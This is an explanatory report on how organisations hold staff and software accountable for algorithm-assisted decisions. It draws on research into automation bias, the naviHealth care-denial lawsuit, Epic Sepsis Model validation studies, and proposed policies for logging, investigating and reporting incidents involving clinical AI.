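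Lenient decisions increased by about half among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Part of that increase may have come from another change in the law, which required judges to consider the risk levels. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases and attributed most of the increase to the recommendation itself. The rate of lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points among people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. These defendants were obviously low-risk, so judges learned little from the score.

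The study observed decisions but not blame, so other explanations are possible. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they had to give a reason for departing from it, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Others may have been doing what the legislature asked. Shielding judges from blame is also not necessarily harmful. If judges had been jailing people out of fear of bad publicity, the recommendation corrected a bad incentive. The recommendation's effect depends on where the cut-off is set. In Kentucky, 90% of defendants qualified for a lenient recommendation, although judges had previously been lenient in only 32% of cases.

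### Tennis officials under machine review

Consequences can also change which mistakes people make. In professional tennis, officials call a ball in or out without help. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye then showed the whole stadium where the ball had landed. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared the officials' original calls in 109 men's matches without challenges and 589 with them. Hawk-Eye had recorded the ball in both groups, so the researchers could check every call against the same standard.

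Umpires could easily correct a wrong "in" call, because reversing it usually settled the point. A wrong "out" call stopped play, so after overturning it the umpire had to judge whether to award the point or replay it, and the players could dispute that judgment.

Once players could challenge calls, officials called more close balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. Among balls up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Players' challenges corrected 33.8% of wrong "in" calls near the line and 21.6% of wrong "out" calls. Officials therefore moved towards the calls that were more likely to be corrected when wrong, so they seem to have been avoiding the more awkward reversals, those of "out" calls, rather than reversals in general.

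Tournaments did not adopt the system at random. When Almog and colleagues kept only tournaments they could observe both with and without challenges, the gap between the changes on the two sides of the line shrank from 14.5 points to 10.2 and was no longer statistically significant. But they also found that, within matches, officials' next close calls after a reversal tended to shift away from the kind of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed.

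Officials did not become careless when a machine could correct them. Their error rate within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 points lower with review, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. They also changed their calls even though their grading did not use Hawk-Eye data for the first couple of years, so public correction seems to have been enough without a formal penalty.

The change in officials' calls affects what the review system is worth. If both mistakes are equally bad and correcting them costs nothing, the change justifies spending about 32% more on review than a calculation that ignores it would. If a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" call, the change makes review worth less. Similarly, a hospital that investigates only missed sepsis should expect its staff to treat more patients who don't have sepsis. Before it chooses which cases to review,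 it needs to decide how many unnecessary treatments it will accept.

### Which kinds of accountability reduce errors?

Psychologists began testing this in flight simulators in the 1990s. Skitka's *Automation* reports an experiment in which 80 students tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to events on a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when to act. They knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right. The aid missed six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 among students without it. The aid gave wrong instructions on six other events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of those instructions. Students with the aid still did better overall because it was right most of the time.

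In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability would reduce these errors. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as response speed, did not help in the same way. A ward that monitors how quickly nurses close alerts may therefore get quick responses without better checking.

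The result was weaker among professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested airline pilots in similar situations and found that telling them they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. The study gives managers little reason to expect that telling experienced staff they are accountable will make them more careful.

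Managers also have to choose whether to judge people on how they reached a decision (process accountability), how it turned out (outcome accountability), or both. In 1996 Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that process accountability improved people's judgement in some respects, whereas outcome accountability mainly made it less consistent. But in a ten-month forecasting tournament that Chang, Atanasov and colleagues described in 2017, more than a thousand people were randomly assigned to different kinds of accountability, and those who answered for outcomes forecast more accurately than those who answered for their process. The gap grew over time. Process accountability was better at getting people to share what they knew, and combining the two kept some of both advantages.

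Feedback probably explains much of the difference. The forecasters answered many questions and learned the correct answers, so luck tended to even out. A nurse makes too few overrides for a reliable individual score and often never learns whether a dismissed alert was false. It therefore makes sense to judge a whole ward or the software by outcomes, and an individual nurse by the process they followed. Wilkins, in an Arizona State University thesis, adds that much accountability research concerns people dealing with other people, so it may not apply to people working with machines.

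Outcome accountability can even penalise good judgement. Anna, the caseworker who was right in 60 of her 80 overrides, would receive 200 penalty points if each of her 20 wrong overrides carried 10 points. If she had followed the advice in all 80 cases, she would have made 60 errors at 2 points each, for a total of 120. Her overrides reduced the number of errors by 40 but would have raised her penalty by 80 points.

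Pressure over outcomes can also lead people to follow the system more without making them more accurate. Angelova and colleagues found this effect in judges facing re-election.

Process accountability has its own risk, which Patil, Tetlock and Mellers called "mindless conformity". If a reviewer asks only whether the nurse followed the procedure, and the procedure is to follow the alert, she can pass every review without thinking. The reviewer also has to ask what the nurse knew about the patient.

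### Feedback without penalties at Zara

An organisation can sometimes change how staff use a system simply by showing them better information. At the fashion retailer Zara, a manager for each country sets clearance prices with support from a small committee. In a 2008 pilot, software that recommended prices raised revenue by almost 6%, but managers often ignored its recommendations after Zara introduced it in 2010. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied seven sales campaigns to find out why.

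Managers were still using their old rule of thumb, which focused on how soon the stock would run out. They departed from the software more often when they expected stock to last longer. In countries where Zara owned the shops, they also departed from it more often when they had more prices to set.

Zara wanted managers to adopt the software voluntarily, so it changed the screen instead of imposing the recommended prices. It first displayed the revenue measure that the software was trying to maximise, which had no significant effect. It then added a reference point to show managers whether a figure was good or bad. With both changes in place, franchise managers' adherence to the recommendations rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%. UCLA Anderson Review reports that adherence rose only slightly in countries where Zara owned the shops, because managers there had already begun to consider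 the revenue measure.

Following the software more often was an improvement at Zara because the pilot had shown that the software's prices earned more. Elsewhere, a higher rate of agreement may make decisions worse. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer could improve forecasts by overriding the model, but their overrides could do harm when others pressured them or their incentives were badly aligned.

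A hospital can copy the useful part of Zara's method by showing nurses the software's recent error rates on their ward next to those for earlier months. Nurses can then adjust their judgement without anyone telling them to agree with the software more often.

### When only one choice is left

Targets and restrictions can leave staff with a choice in theory but only one acceptable answer. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility by asking 274 participants to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions each time, and an AI system let participants choose from all six, four, two or one. Participants could also reject all the actions. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash so that all participants experienced a failure.

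Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with more, and felt they had done less to cause it. There was no significant difference between having two, four and six actions, so removing bad options did not weaken people's sense of responsibility as long as they still had a real choice. The right to reject everything made little difference, and participants used it in fewer than 2% of decisions.

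People given only one action also made better decisions in the first nine emergencies, because the AI always left the right action available. The participants were not trained operators, nothing real was at stake, and feeling less responsible is different from being less responsible. But an employer that wants staff to feel responsible for a decision has to leave them at least two options they can realistically choose.

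### naviHealth and the 1% target

The company naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay, such as rehabilitation in a nursing home, for private insurance plans under Medicare, the American public health programme for older people. It has worked for UnitedHealthcare since 2019, and UnitedHealth Group bought it in 2020. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with records of similar patients. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* explains that the software predicts what care the patient will need and for how long.

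In 2023 Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT, investigated how naviHealth's staff used these predictions. According to STAT's summary in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, the company set an overall target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted days. Employees were under pressure to follow the predictions almost exactly or lose their jobs. UnitedHealth and naviHealth told the reporters that the algorithm was only a guide.

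A 1% margin leaves very little room for judgement. Suppose the target applied to one member of staff with 50 patients, each predicted to stay 20 days. The predictions total 1,000 days, so the margin is 10 days. Two patients who each need five extra days would use it all. After that, she could give another patient an extra day only if someone else left earlier than predicted.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) describes the lead case, in which Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also explains that the "90% error rate" often attributed to the software comes from the complaint's allegation that about 90% of appealed denials were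 reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The 99,800 denials that weren't appealed could include many mistakes or few, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), it told the court that naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but can't refuse it. If a coordinator can't tell whether a stay qualifies, one of about 122 doctors reviews the patient's information and decides.

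This reply covers who signs the refusals, but the reported target applies to an earlier step. A coordinator who thinks a patient needs another week can approve it herself. If her job depends on keeping to the predicted date, she has a reason to send the case to a doctor instead. So every refusal could come from a doctor even though the algorithm influenced which patients risked one. Whether that happened depends on how the company enforced the target and how independently the doctors decided, and no court has yet determined either.

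The court has treated staff incentives as relevant evidence. Federal law blocked several of the families' claims, but two contract claims survived because UnitedHealthcare's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* required UnitedHealth to produce records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and the doctors who make recommendations. The records must go back to November 2017 so the families can compare the incentives before and after the software arrived. The company must also produce documents from its internal AI review board, but not the software's source code. The order cites a Senate report's finding that UnitedHealthcare's rate of refusing such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH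 Predict. The timing fits the families' account but does not show whether the software, the target or some other change caused the increase.

The case is still at an early stage. On 1 September 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth add a new defence, the filed rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing rates filed with a regulator. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the families have until 31 December to ask for class action status, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because the court asked both sides in September to propose extensions. naviHealth has been called Home & Community Care since 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

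### A model policy

A hospital could adopt the following rules for its sepsis alert, and other organisations could adapt them:

1. Staff may depart from the advice when they have a reason connected with the case. Nobody sets a target for how often they override it or agree with it.
2. The software selects decisions at random and asks for a one-sentence reason. A decision has the same chance of selection whether the user followed the advice or overrode it.
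3. The hospital provides time for reviewing cases and giving reasons. When time runs out, staff report what they could not review, and managers answer for it.
4. Managers may not discipline staff, mark them down or give them worse shifts for a decision made in good faith. Good faith means that the user considered the information she had, reached a view about the case and recorded it honestly.
5. The hospital reserves discipline for recklessness and concealment.
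6. Managers' own targets concern patients' results and completed reviews, and never agreement with the software.

The first rule excludes minimum override quotas as well as maximum ones. A manager worried about complacency might require staff to override 10% of recommendations. If the system is wrong in 40 of 1,000 cases, at least 60 of the 100 required overrides would be mistakes.

Under the second rule, the software should prompt the user for a reason soon after the decision, before anyone knows how the patient fared, but wait if the patient needs urgent treatment. With a 5% sample of 1,000 decisions, 80 of them overrides, it would request reasons for 46 decisions to follow the advice and four overrides. Four overrides are too few to learn much from, but the safety officer can study the other 76 in the records without taking up users' time. If the hospital wants a reason for every dismissed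 sepsis alert, it should ask for one line and require the same when a nurse accepts an alert.

If each of the 50 explanations takes two minutes, they will use 100 of the 405 minutes the ward has for reviewing alerts. Unless the hospital adds that time, the policy will reduce the checking it is supposed to improve.

The fourth rule is the easiest to evade, because a manager can always find another reason for a poor rating. Once a year, someone outside the ward should check whether staff who often disagree with the software get worse ratings, worse shifts or fewer promotions than their colleagues. Staff also need a way to complain that doesn't go through the manager concerned.

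### Is this too lenient?

A patient's family could reasonably object to these rules if a nurse dismissed an alert, the patient died, and the hospital did nothing to her because it decided she had acted in good faith. People who expect no punishment may take less care, and almost anyone can claim to have meant well. Parsons and Rodman argue that clinicians decide differently when they have something at stake, which supports the objection.

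Patient safety specialists answer it with the idea of a "just culture", which draws on the work of the psychologist James Reason and which David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, developed for hospitals. They distinguish between kinds of conduct and respond to each differently:

| Conduct | Example on the sepsis ward | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A nurse examines the patient but misreads the signs | Support her and look for causes that could mislead others |
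| Risky habit | She closes alerts after a glance at the score, as everyone on the ward does | Coach her and remove the reasons for the habit |
| Recklessness | She has time and knows the danger, but closes alerts unread so that she can leave early | Discipline |
| Concealment | After the patient gets worse, she records an examination that never took place | Discipline, even if the patient recovers |

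The argument is that punishing honest errors does little to prevent them, because nobody chooses to make them, but discourages people from reporting them. A hospital that doesn't hear about an error can't correct the screen or the staffing that contributed to it. To separate an honest error from something worse, investigators can ask whether an equally competent colleague might have done the same in the same situation. This substitution test makes good faith harder to fake because it doesn't depend on what the nurse says about her intentions.

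The nurse in the family's example also faces consequences. She has to explain her decision to colleagues who can judge it. Her professional regulator can still act, and the family can still sue. If she keeps making poor decisions, the hospital can retrain her, supervise her or move her to other work, because it has to protect patients whether or not she is to blame. The example of the tennis officials gives some reason to think that people respond to having their mistakes exposed, even without a formal penalty.

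Evidence that a just culture makes care safer is limited, and many hospitals that adopt the term still blame individuals. The approach also lets the employer decide what counts as reckless, and an employer may prefer to call a nurse reckless than to admit that the ward was understaffed. Someone outside the ward's management should therefore classify the conduct, if possible without knowing whether the patient survived. The same categories should apply to managers. It is also concealment if a manager knows that staff have half the time they need and still reports that they reviewed every alert.

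## Keeping records and investigating harm

Managers can tell an honest error from recklessness only if they know what the user saw and did. Medical records usually show how staff treated a patient, but not what the software calculated or displayed. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format, MedLog, for recording this information. Each time a model runs, MedLog creates a record with nine fields: times and identifiers, the model and its version, the user, the patient, the inputs, the model's internal working, the output, the outcome and any feedback. The record starts when the calculation does, so even failed calculations are recorded, and the outcome can be added months later.

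An investigator also needs to know what the user opened and for how long, which many electronic record systems already log. For the sepsis alert, the hospital and the developer could divide the records as follows:

| Record | What it can show | Who holds it | Keep it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, with the time of each test and the time the software received it | Whether the data were wrong or old | Hospital | As long as the medical record |
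| Software version, threshold and settings | Whether a rerun gives the same answer | Hospital and developer; the developer also keeps a working copy of each version | As long as the medical record |
| Output as displayed, including scores that raised no alert | What the user saw | Hospital | As long as the medical record |
| What the user opened and for how long | How much attention each alert could have received | Hospital | One year, or until any investigation or claim ends |
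| Decision and reason | What the user thought at the time | Hospital | As long as the medical record |
| Later diagnosis, treatment and outcome | Whether the advice and the decision were right | Hospital | As long as the medical record |
| Reports of faults and near misses | Who already knew about a problem | Hospital and developer | Until claims about the software are no longer possible |

Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that deploy AI systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*), and developers must do the same (Article 19, text published by the Future of Life Institute). In England, a patient generally has three years to sue, and that period may not start until she learns that something went wrong. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months could therefore lose the evidence before the patient or her family asks what happened.

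Complete logs are large. In an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, MedLog produced 223,840 records about 212 patients in 114 days. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping summaries longer than details, or recording details only in risky cases. Selecting cases by risk would be a mistake for a sepsis alert, because patients the software misses look low-risk, so their details would go unrecorded. The Bern team saved space by storing links to values in the hospital's database. This works only if the database keeps old values. Otherwise, once the laboratory corrects a result, the log will show the corrected value instead of the one the software used.

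### Does logging become surveillance?

A log detailed enough to show why a nurse missed one patient also records how many seconds she spends on every alert. Staff may reasonably fear that managers will use it against them. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* describes an audit of Romanian hospital nurses that drew on web and data-export logs linked to their accounts. If the logs showed that a nurse had moved identifiable patient data to an unapproved AI tool, the researchers counted all ten of her audited interactions as breaches of procedure. This rule shows how one logged event can affect the assessment of a person's other work, although the researchers also reported results without it, and hospitals have good reasons to protect patient data.

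Surveillance can also spoil the data. Noori and colleagues warn that people may start working towards whatever the log measures. A nurse who knows that short reviews count against her could leave each alert open for two minutes while she does something else.

Without a log, however, she may be worse off. The medical record would still show that she dismissed an alert, but not how many others she had to deal with. A hospital can keep that protection while limiting misuse:

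- Managers' routine reports contain pooled figures without names.
- Only the safety officer may link a name to screen activity, and only to investigate an incident, a complaint or a pattern that could endanger patients, such as alerts closed within two seconds.
- The system records everyone who consults the log.
- The nurse sees her own entries before anyone interviews her about them.

Noori and colleagues recommend giving clinicians strong representation on the body that governs the logs. The AI Act will require employers to tell staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but notice alone doesn't limit what managers do with the logs.

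### Investigating a 20-second dismissal

At 02:40 the sepsis software raises an alert for a patient whose score is 52, just above the threshold of 50. The nurse covering alerts that night dismisses it after 20 seconds. The patient has sepsis and dies two days later. The log shows that the score relied on a lactate result from 22 hours earlier and that the nurse received 30 alerts between 02:00 and 03:00.

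*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cautions that a harmful output does not by itself show who was responsible. Neither does the 20-second dismissal, although it looks damning. The safety officer first preserves the logs and the software version, then asks five questions in order.

**Was the input right?** The software used an old lactate result, which was normal. A sample taken at midnight showed a dangerously high level, but a fault in the laboratory's connection delayed the result until 03:25. When the developer reruns the software with the new result, the score is 84.

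The system performed as specified. The fault was in the specification, which required it to use the latest available result, however old. The Bern unit found a similar weakness in BEACON, a model that predicts organ failure. Among patients who deteriorated within eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the last laboratory measurement was under two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Some patients with older measurements may have looked less ill, which would explain why nobody had retested them, but all of them were about to deteriorate. BEACON's developers had anticipated the problem and found only a minor effect in earlier tests, but those tests excluded times when important measurements were missing. Developers therefore need to deliberately test how a system performs with old data.

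**Could the user have known?** The screen showed a normal lactate result without its age. The patient's last recorded observations were close to normal, and nobody had noted any confusion. The nurse could have found the age on another page, but she had no reason to look.

She did not have time to spend six minutes on each of the 30 reviews, which would have taken 180 minutes, because she had only 60. The log shows that she spent six minutes on each of the eight highest-scoring alerts and about 20 seconds on each of the other 22, for a total of 55 minutes. With a score of 84, this patient would have been among the eight, so the old result both made him look healthier and moved him down the queue. Managers could have expected busy hours like this one, because alerts tend to cluster when patients arrive. In Bern, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission, and the unit stopped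 sending those to doctors.

**Did anyone ignore earlier warnings?** Staff had reported late laboratory results three times in two months, and the IT department had closed each report once the connection recovered. Two other hospitals had complained to the developer about old results. The developer planned to show each result's age in its next release but had not warned its other customers.

| Finding | Who has to explain it |
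|---|---|
| A 22-hour-old result stood in for a delayed one | Head of hospital IT |
| The software accepted results of any age | Developer, and the medical director who set no age limit |
| The screen hid the result's age | Developer |
| One nurse had a third of the time she needed | Ward manager, and any executive who refused more staff |
| Five earlier reports led to no warning or correction | Head of hospital IT and developer |

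Most of these people were already named when duties were assigned before launch. The nurse still has to explain the order in which she reviewed the alerts, and she can explain that she started with the highest scores.

The nurse would still have been held responsible if she had received only three alerts that hour, the screen had displayed the lactate result's age in red, and a colleague had told her that the patient was confused. Three reviews would have taken 18 minutes, and she would have had the time, the information and a clear reason to examine him. Even if the age had been hidden, a nurse with only three alerts should normally have examined the patient, because alerts are meant to prompt an examination, though the developer would then share the responsibility. The safety officer also has to find out what she was doing away from the screen, because dismissing an alert in 20 seconds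 could be reasonable if she had just left the patient's bedside.

*Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* separates cases in which the algorithm is faulty from those in which a clinician disregards a correct output. This case has elements of both, since the software correctly raised an alert but misled the nurse about its urgency. If investigators had stopped after finding that she dismissed a correct alert, they would have blamed her and left the fault in place for the next patient.

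### The Epic Sepsis Model

Investigating single deaths can miss a weakness that affects thousands of patients. The best-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic, an American company that sells electronic health records. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

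*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores, calculated every 15 minutes, with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At the threshold tested, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

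They also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to differing definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores from after a clinician had intervened, so flagging patients whom doctors were already treating did little to raise a model's AUC.

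Jercich reports Epic's response in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital has to set its own. It also argued that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The argument about the 183 patients is somewhat persuasive. The argument about the threshold doesn't answer the main finding, because the AUC covers every possible threshold, and a higher one would have missed even more than the 67% of cases missed at the tested threshold. The tested threshold was also within Epic's recommended range.

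Epic released a second version of its sepsis algorithm in August 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, development began in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study can't have prompted it. The new version uses an international clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it to their own patients.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version did better at all four. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston.

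| Evaluation | Version | AUC per patient | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | First | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2026 | First | 0.65–0.84 | 60% (fixed for comparison) | 7–14% |
| Four health systems, 2026 | Second, tuned | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed for comparison) | 13–26% |
| Tufts, 2026 | Second, not tuned | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

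These figures are less reassuring than they look. The 2026 study excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases. The score needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 to 37 across the four systems, so a threshold that works in one hospital could fail badly in another.

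The model's measured performance in the Tufts study also depended on how it was evaluated. Counting each patient's highest score gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Judging each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences, gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong, Currey and colleagues advise hospitals to silence repeat alerts to reduce the burden. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later true ones. Hospitals should therefore test a silencing rule as carefully as the model.

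### Who should have found the gap?

As with the invented alert, nurses could not have discovered how many cases the model missed, but they did notice that there were too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained.

Epic was in the best position to find the problem first, because it knew how it had defined sepsis and could have checked how much of the reported accuracy came from patients whose sepsis clinicians had already recognised. Each hospital using the model also had a duty to check it, and held the same kind of scores and patient data that the Michigan researchers used. No one could rely on the developer's figures alone, because performance varied too much between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability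 to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses.

Hospitals using the model have had a published warning about it since June 2021, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. Keeping that version isn't necessarily negligent, since it reached an AUC of 0.84 in one of the four health systems, but a hospital that keeps it should have local results showing that it works there. If a patient is missed and the hospital has no such results, its managers bear more responsibility than the nurse.

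### When to suspend the system

A system that passes its first test can get worse as patients, equipment or practice change, a problem known as drift. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* mentions a STAT analysis that found drift in Epic's model. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) says that clinicians often rely on occasional manual checks of performance, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices.

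*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) defines deterioration as performance falling below the original test result by more than a margin chosen in advance:

current performance < baseline performance − margin.

Suppose the sepsis hospital has 50 patients with sepsis a month and normally misses 10. Its backup, a paper checklist that nurses complete every four hours, would miss about 20. The hospital could adopt this rule:

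| Missed cases in a month | Action | Chance in a normal month | Chance if the miss rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or more | Investigate, and use the checklist alongside the software | 3% | 90% |
| 20 or more, or a second month in a row with at least 16 | Suspend the software and rely on the checklist | About 0.1% for each route | 55% for reaching 20 in a single month |

If the miss rate doubled, the hospital would suspend the software within two months about 92% of the time. The threshold is 20 because above that level the backup checklist would probably find more patients than the software. A hospital with no backup can't sensibly set a threshold, since switching off even a poor alert would remove the useful warnings it still gives.

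Counting missed cases is slow, because someone has to establish the diagnoses first. It can also make the software look more accurate than it is. Staff in the Bern unit tested for lactate more often after an alarm (74% within four hours, against 60% at comparable times), so they may also confirm illness more often in flagged patients. Faster signals, such as daily alert counts, can help. In the 24-hospital study, the share of patients with a daily alert rose from 9% to 21% around the arrival of COVID-19, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Daily counts would have shown this change, but not whether the alerts were accurate. Gaube and colleagues also suggest watching for clusters of overrides, IT complaints and slow processing.

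Monitoring a model's inputs can reveal problems even earlier. Clalit Health Services, in Israel, noticed in mid-2023 that the results of one blood test used by its hospitalisation model had shifted, and traced the change to a new test kit introduced in March. In a simulation, the uncorrected shift would have changed the risk estimates of about 1% of patients by more than one percentage point after 18 months. The effect was small, but the test was only one of the model's 48 inputs.

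Some faults, such as software reading another patient's results, justify suspending the system the same day, without first counting how often they occur. Someone on duty must therefore have the authority to switch the system off, including at night. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* recommends that organisations name this person, and those responsible for monitoring and incident review, before they authorise a system. Article 26 of the AI Act will also require organisations to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed.

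### Where to report an incident

The first report goes to the hospital's own incident system. The form should include a field for whether software was involved, because staff may otherwise record a missed patient as "delayed treatment" and nobody will connect the case with the alert. Staff should report near misses there too. The hospital then tells the developer, which may have heard of the same fault elsewhere.

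In the United States, hospitals must notify both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days when a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death. They generally report serious injuries to the manufacturer. The rules are less clear for software that isn't regulated as a device. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* lists where to report problems among the unanswered questions.

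Under the AI Act, a deploying organisation that identifies a serious incident must inform the developer "immediately", which draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The developer then has up to 15 days to report to the authorities, or 10 after a death (European Commission, *Article 73*). The developer must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation. For medical devices, however, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so a death involving the sepsis alert would fall under the existing device rules instead.

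### What the patient is told and can claim

The hospital should tell the family the established facts early, including that software was involved, before deciding who was at fault. In England, a legal duty of candour requires health organisations to tell patients about serious safety incidents and apologise. A first letter about the 20-second dismissal could read: "Software warned staff about your father at 02:40. It was using an old blood result, and the nurse closed the warning without examining him. We are investigating why, and have kept all the records."

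Families also need access to those records. Hashimoto and colleagues note that American privacy law gives patients the right to obtain copies of their health records and request corrections. But Noori and colleagues suggest keeping MedLog separate from the legal medical record and including in that record only the AI outputs that influenced care. This reduces the spread of sensitive data, but a family that asks for "the record" might not receive the inputs or the software version. The hospital should release the log entries about the patient on request, with other patients' details removed. The medical record should at least show that these entries exist. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, from British colorectal surgeons, says the medical record should state the role and extent of AI in each decision.

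The family can ask for an explanation, a correction of the fault and compensation. If earlier treatment would probably have saved the patient, the family may have claims against both the hospital and the developer. They shouldn't have to work out how the two share responsibility. The hospital can compensate the family and then recover the developer's share under the purchase contract.

Other patients may have been harmed without knowing it. The safety officer can use the log to find everyone whose score relied on an old result during the connection faults, then rerun the software with the correct values to see who should have had a higher score. The hospital should contact those who were harmed, because they have no other way of finding out.

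Outside medicine, the affected person often wants a new decision more than money. If Article 22 of the GDPR covers a loan or hiring decision, the person can generally obtain human intervention and contest the result. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require an organisation to tell people when it uses certain high-risk systems to make or assist decisions about them, including in hiring and lending. A rejected applicant can then ask for a review by someone with the authority to change the decision and access to the data behind the recommendation.
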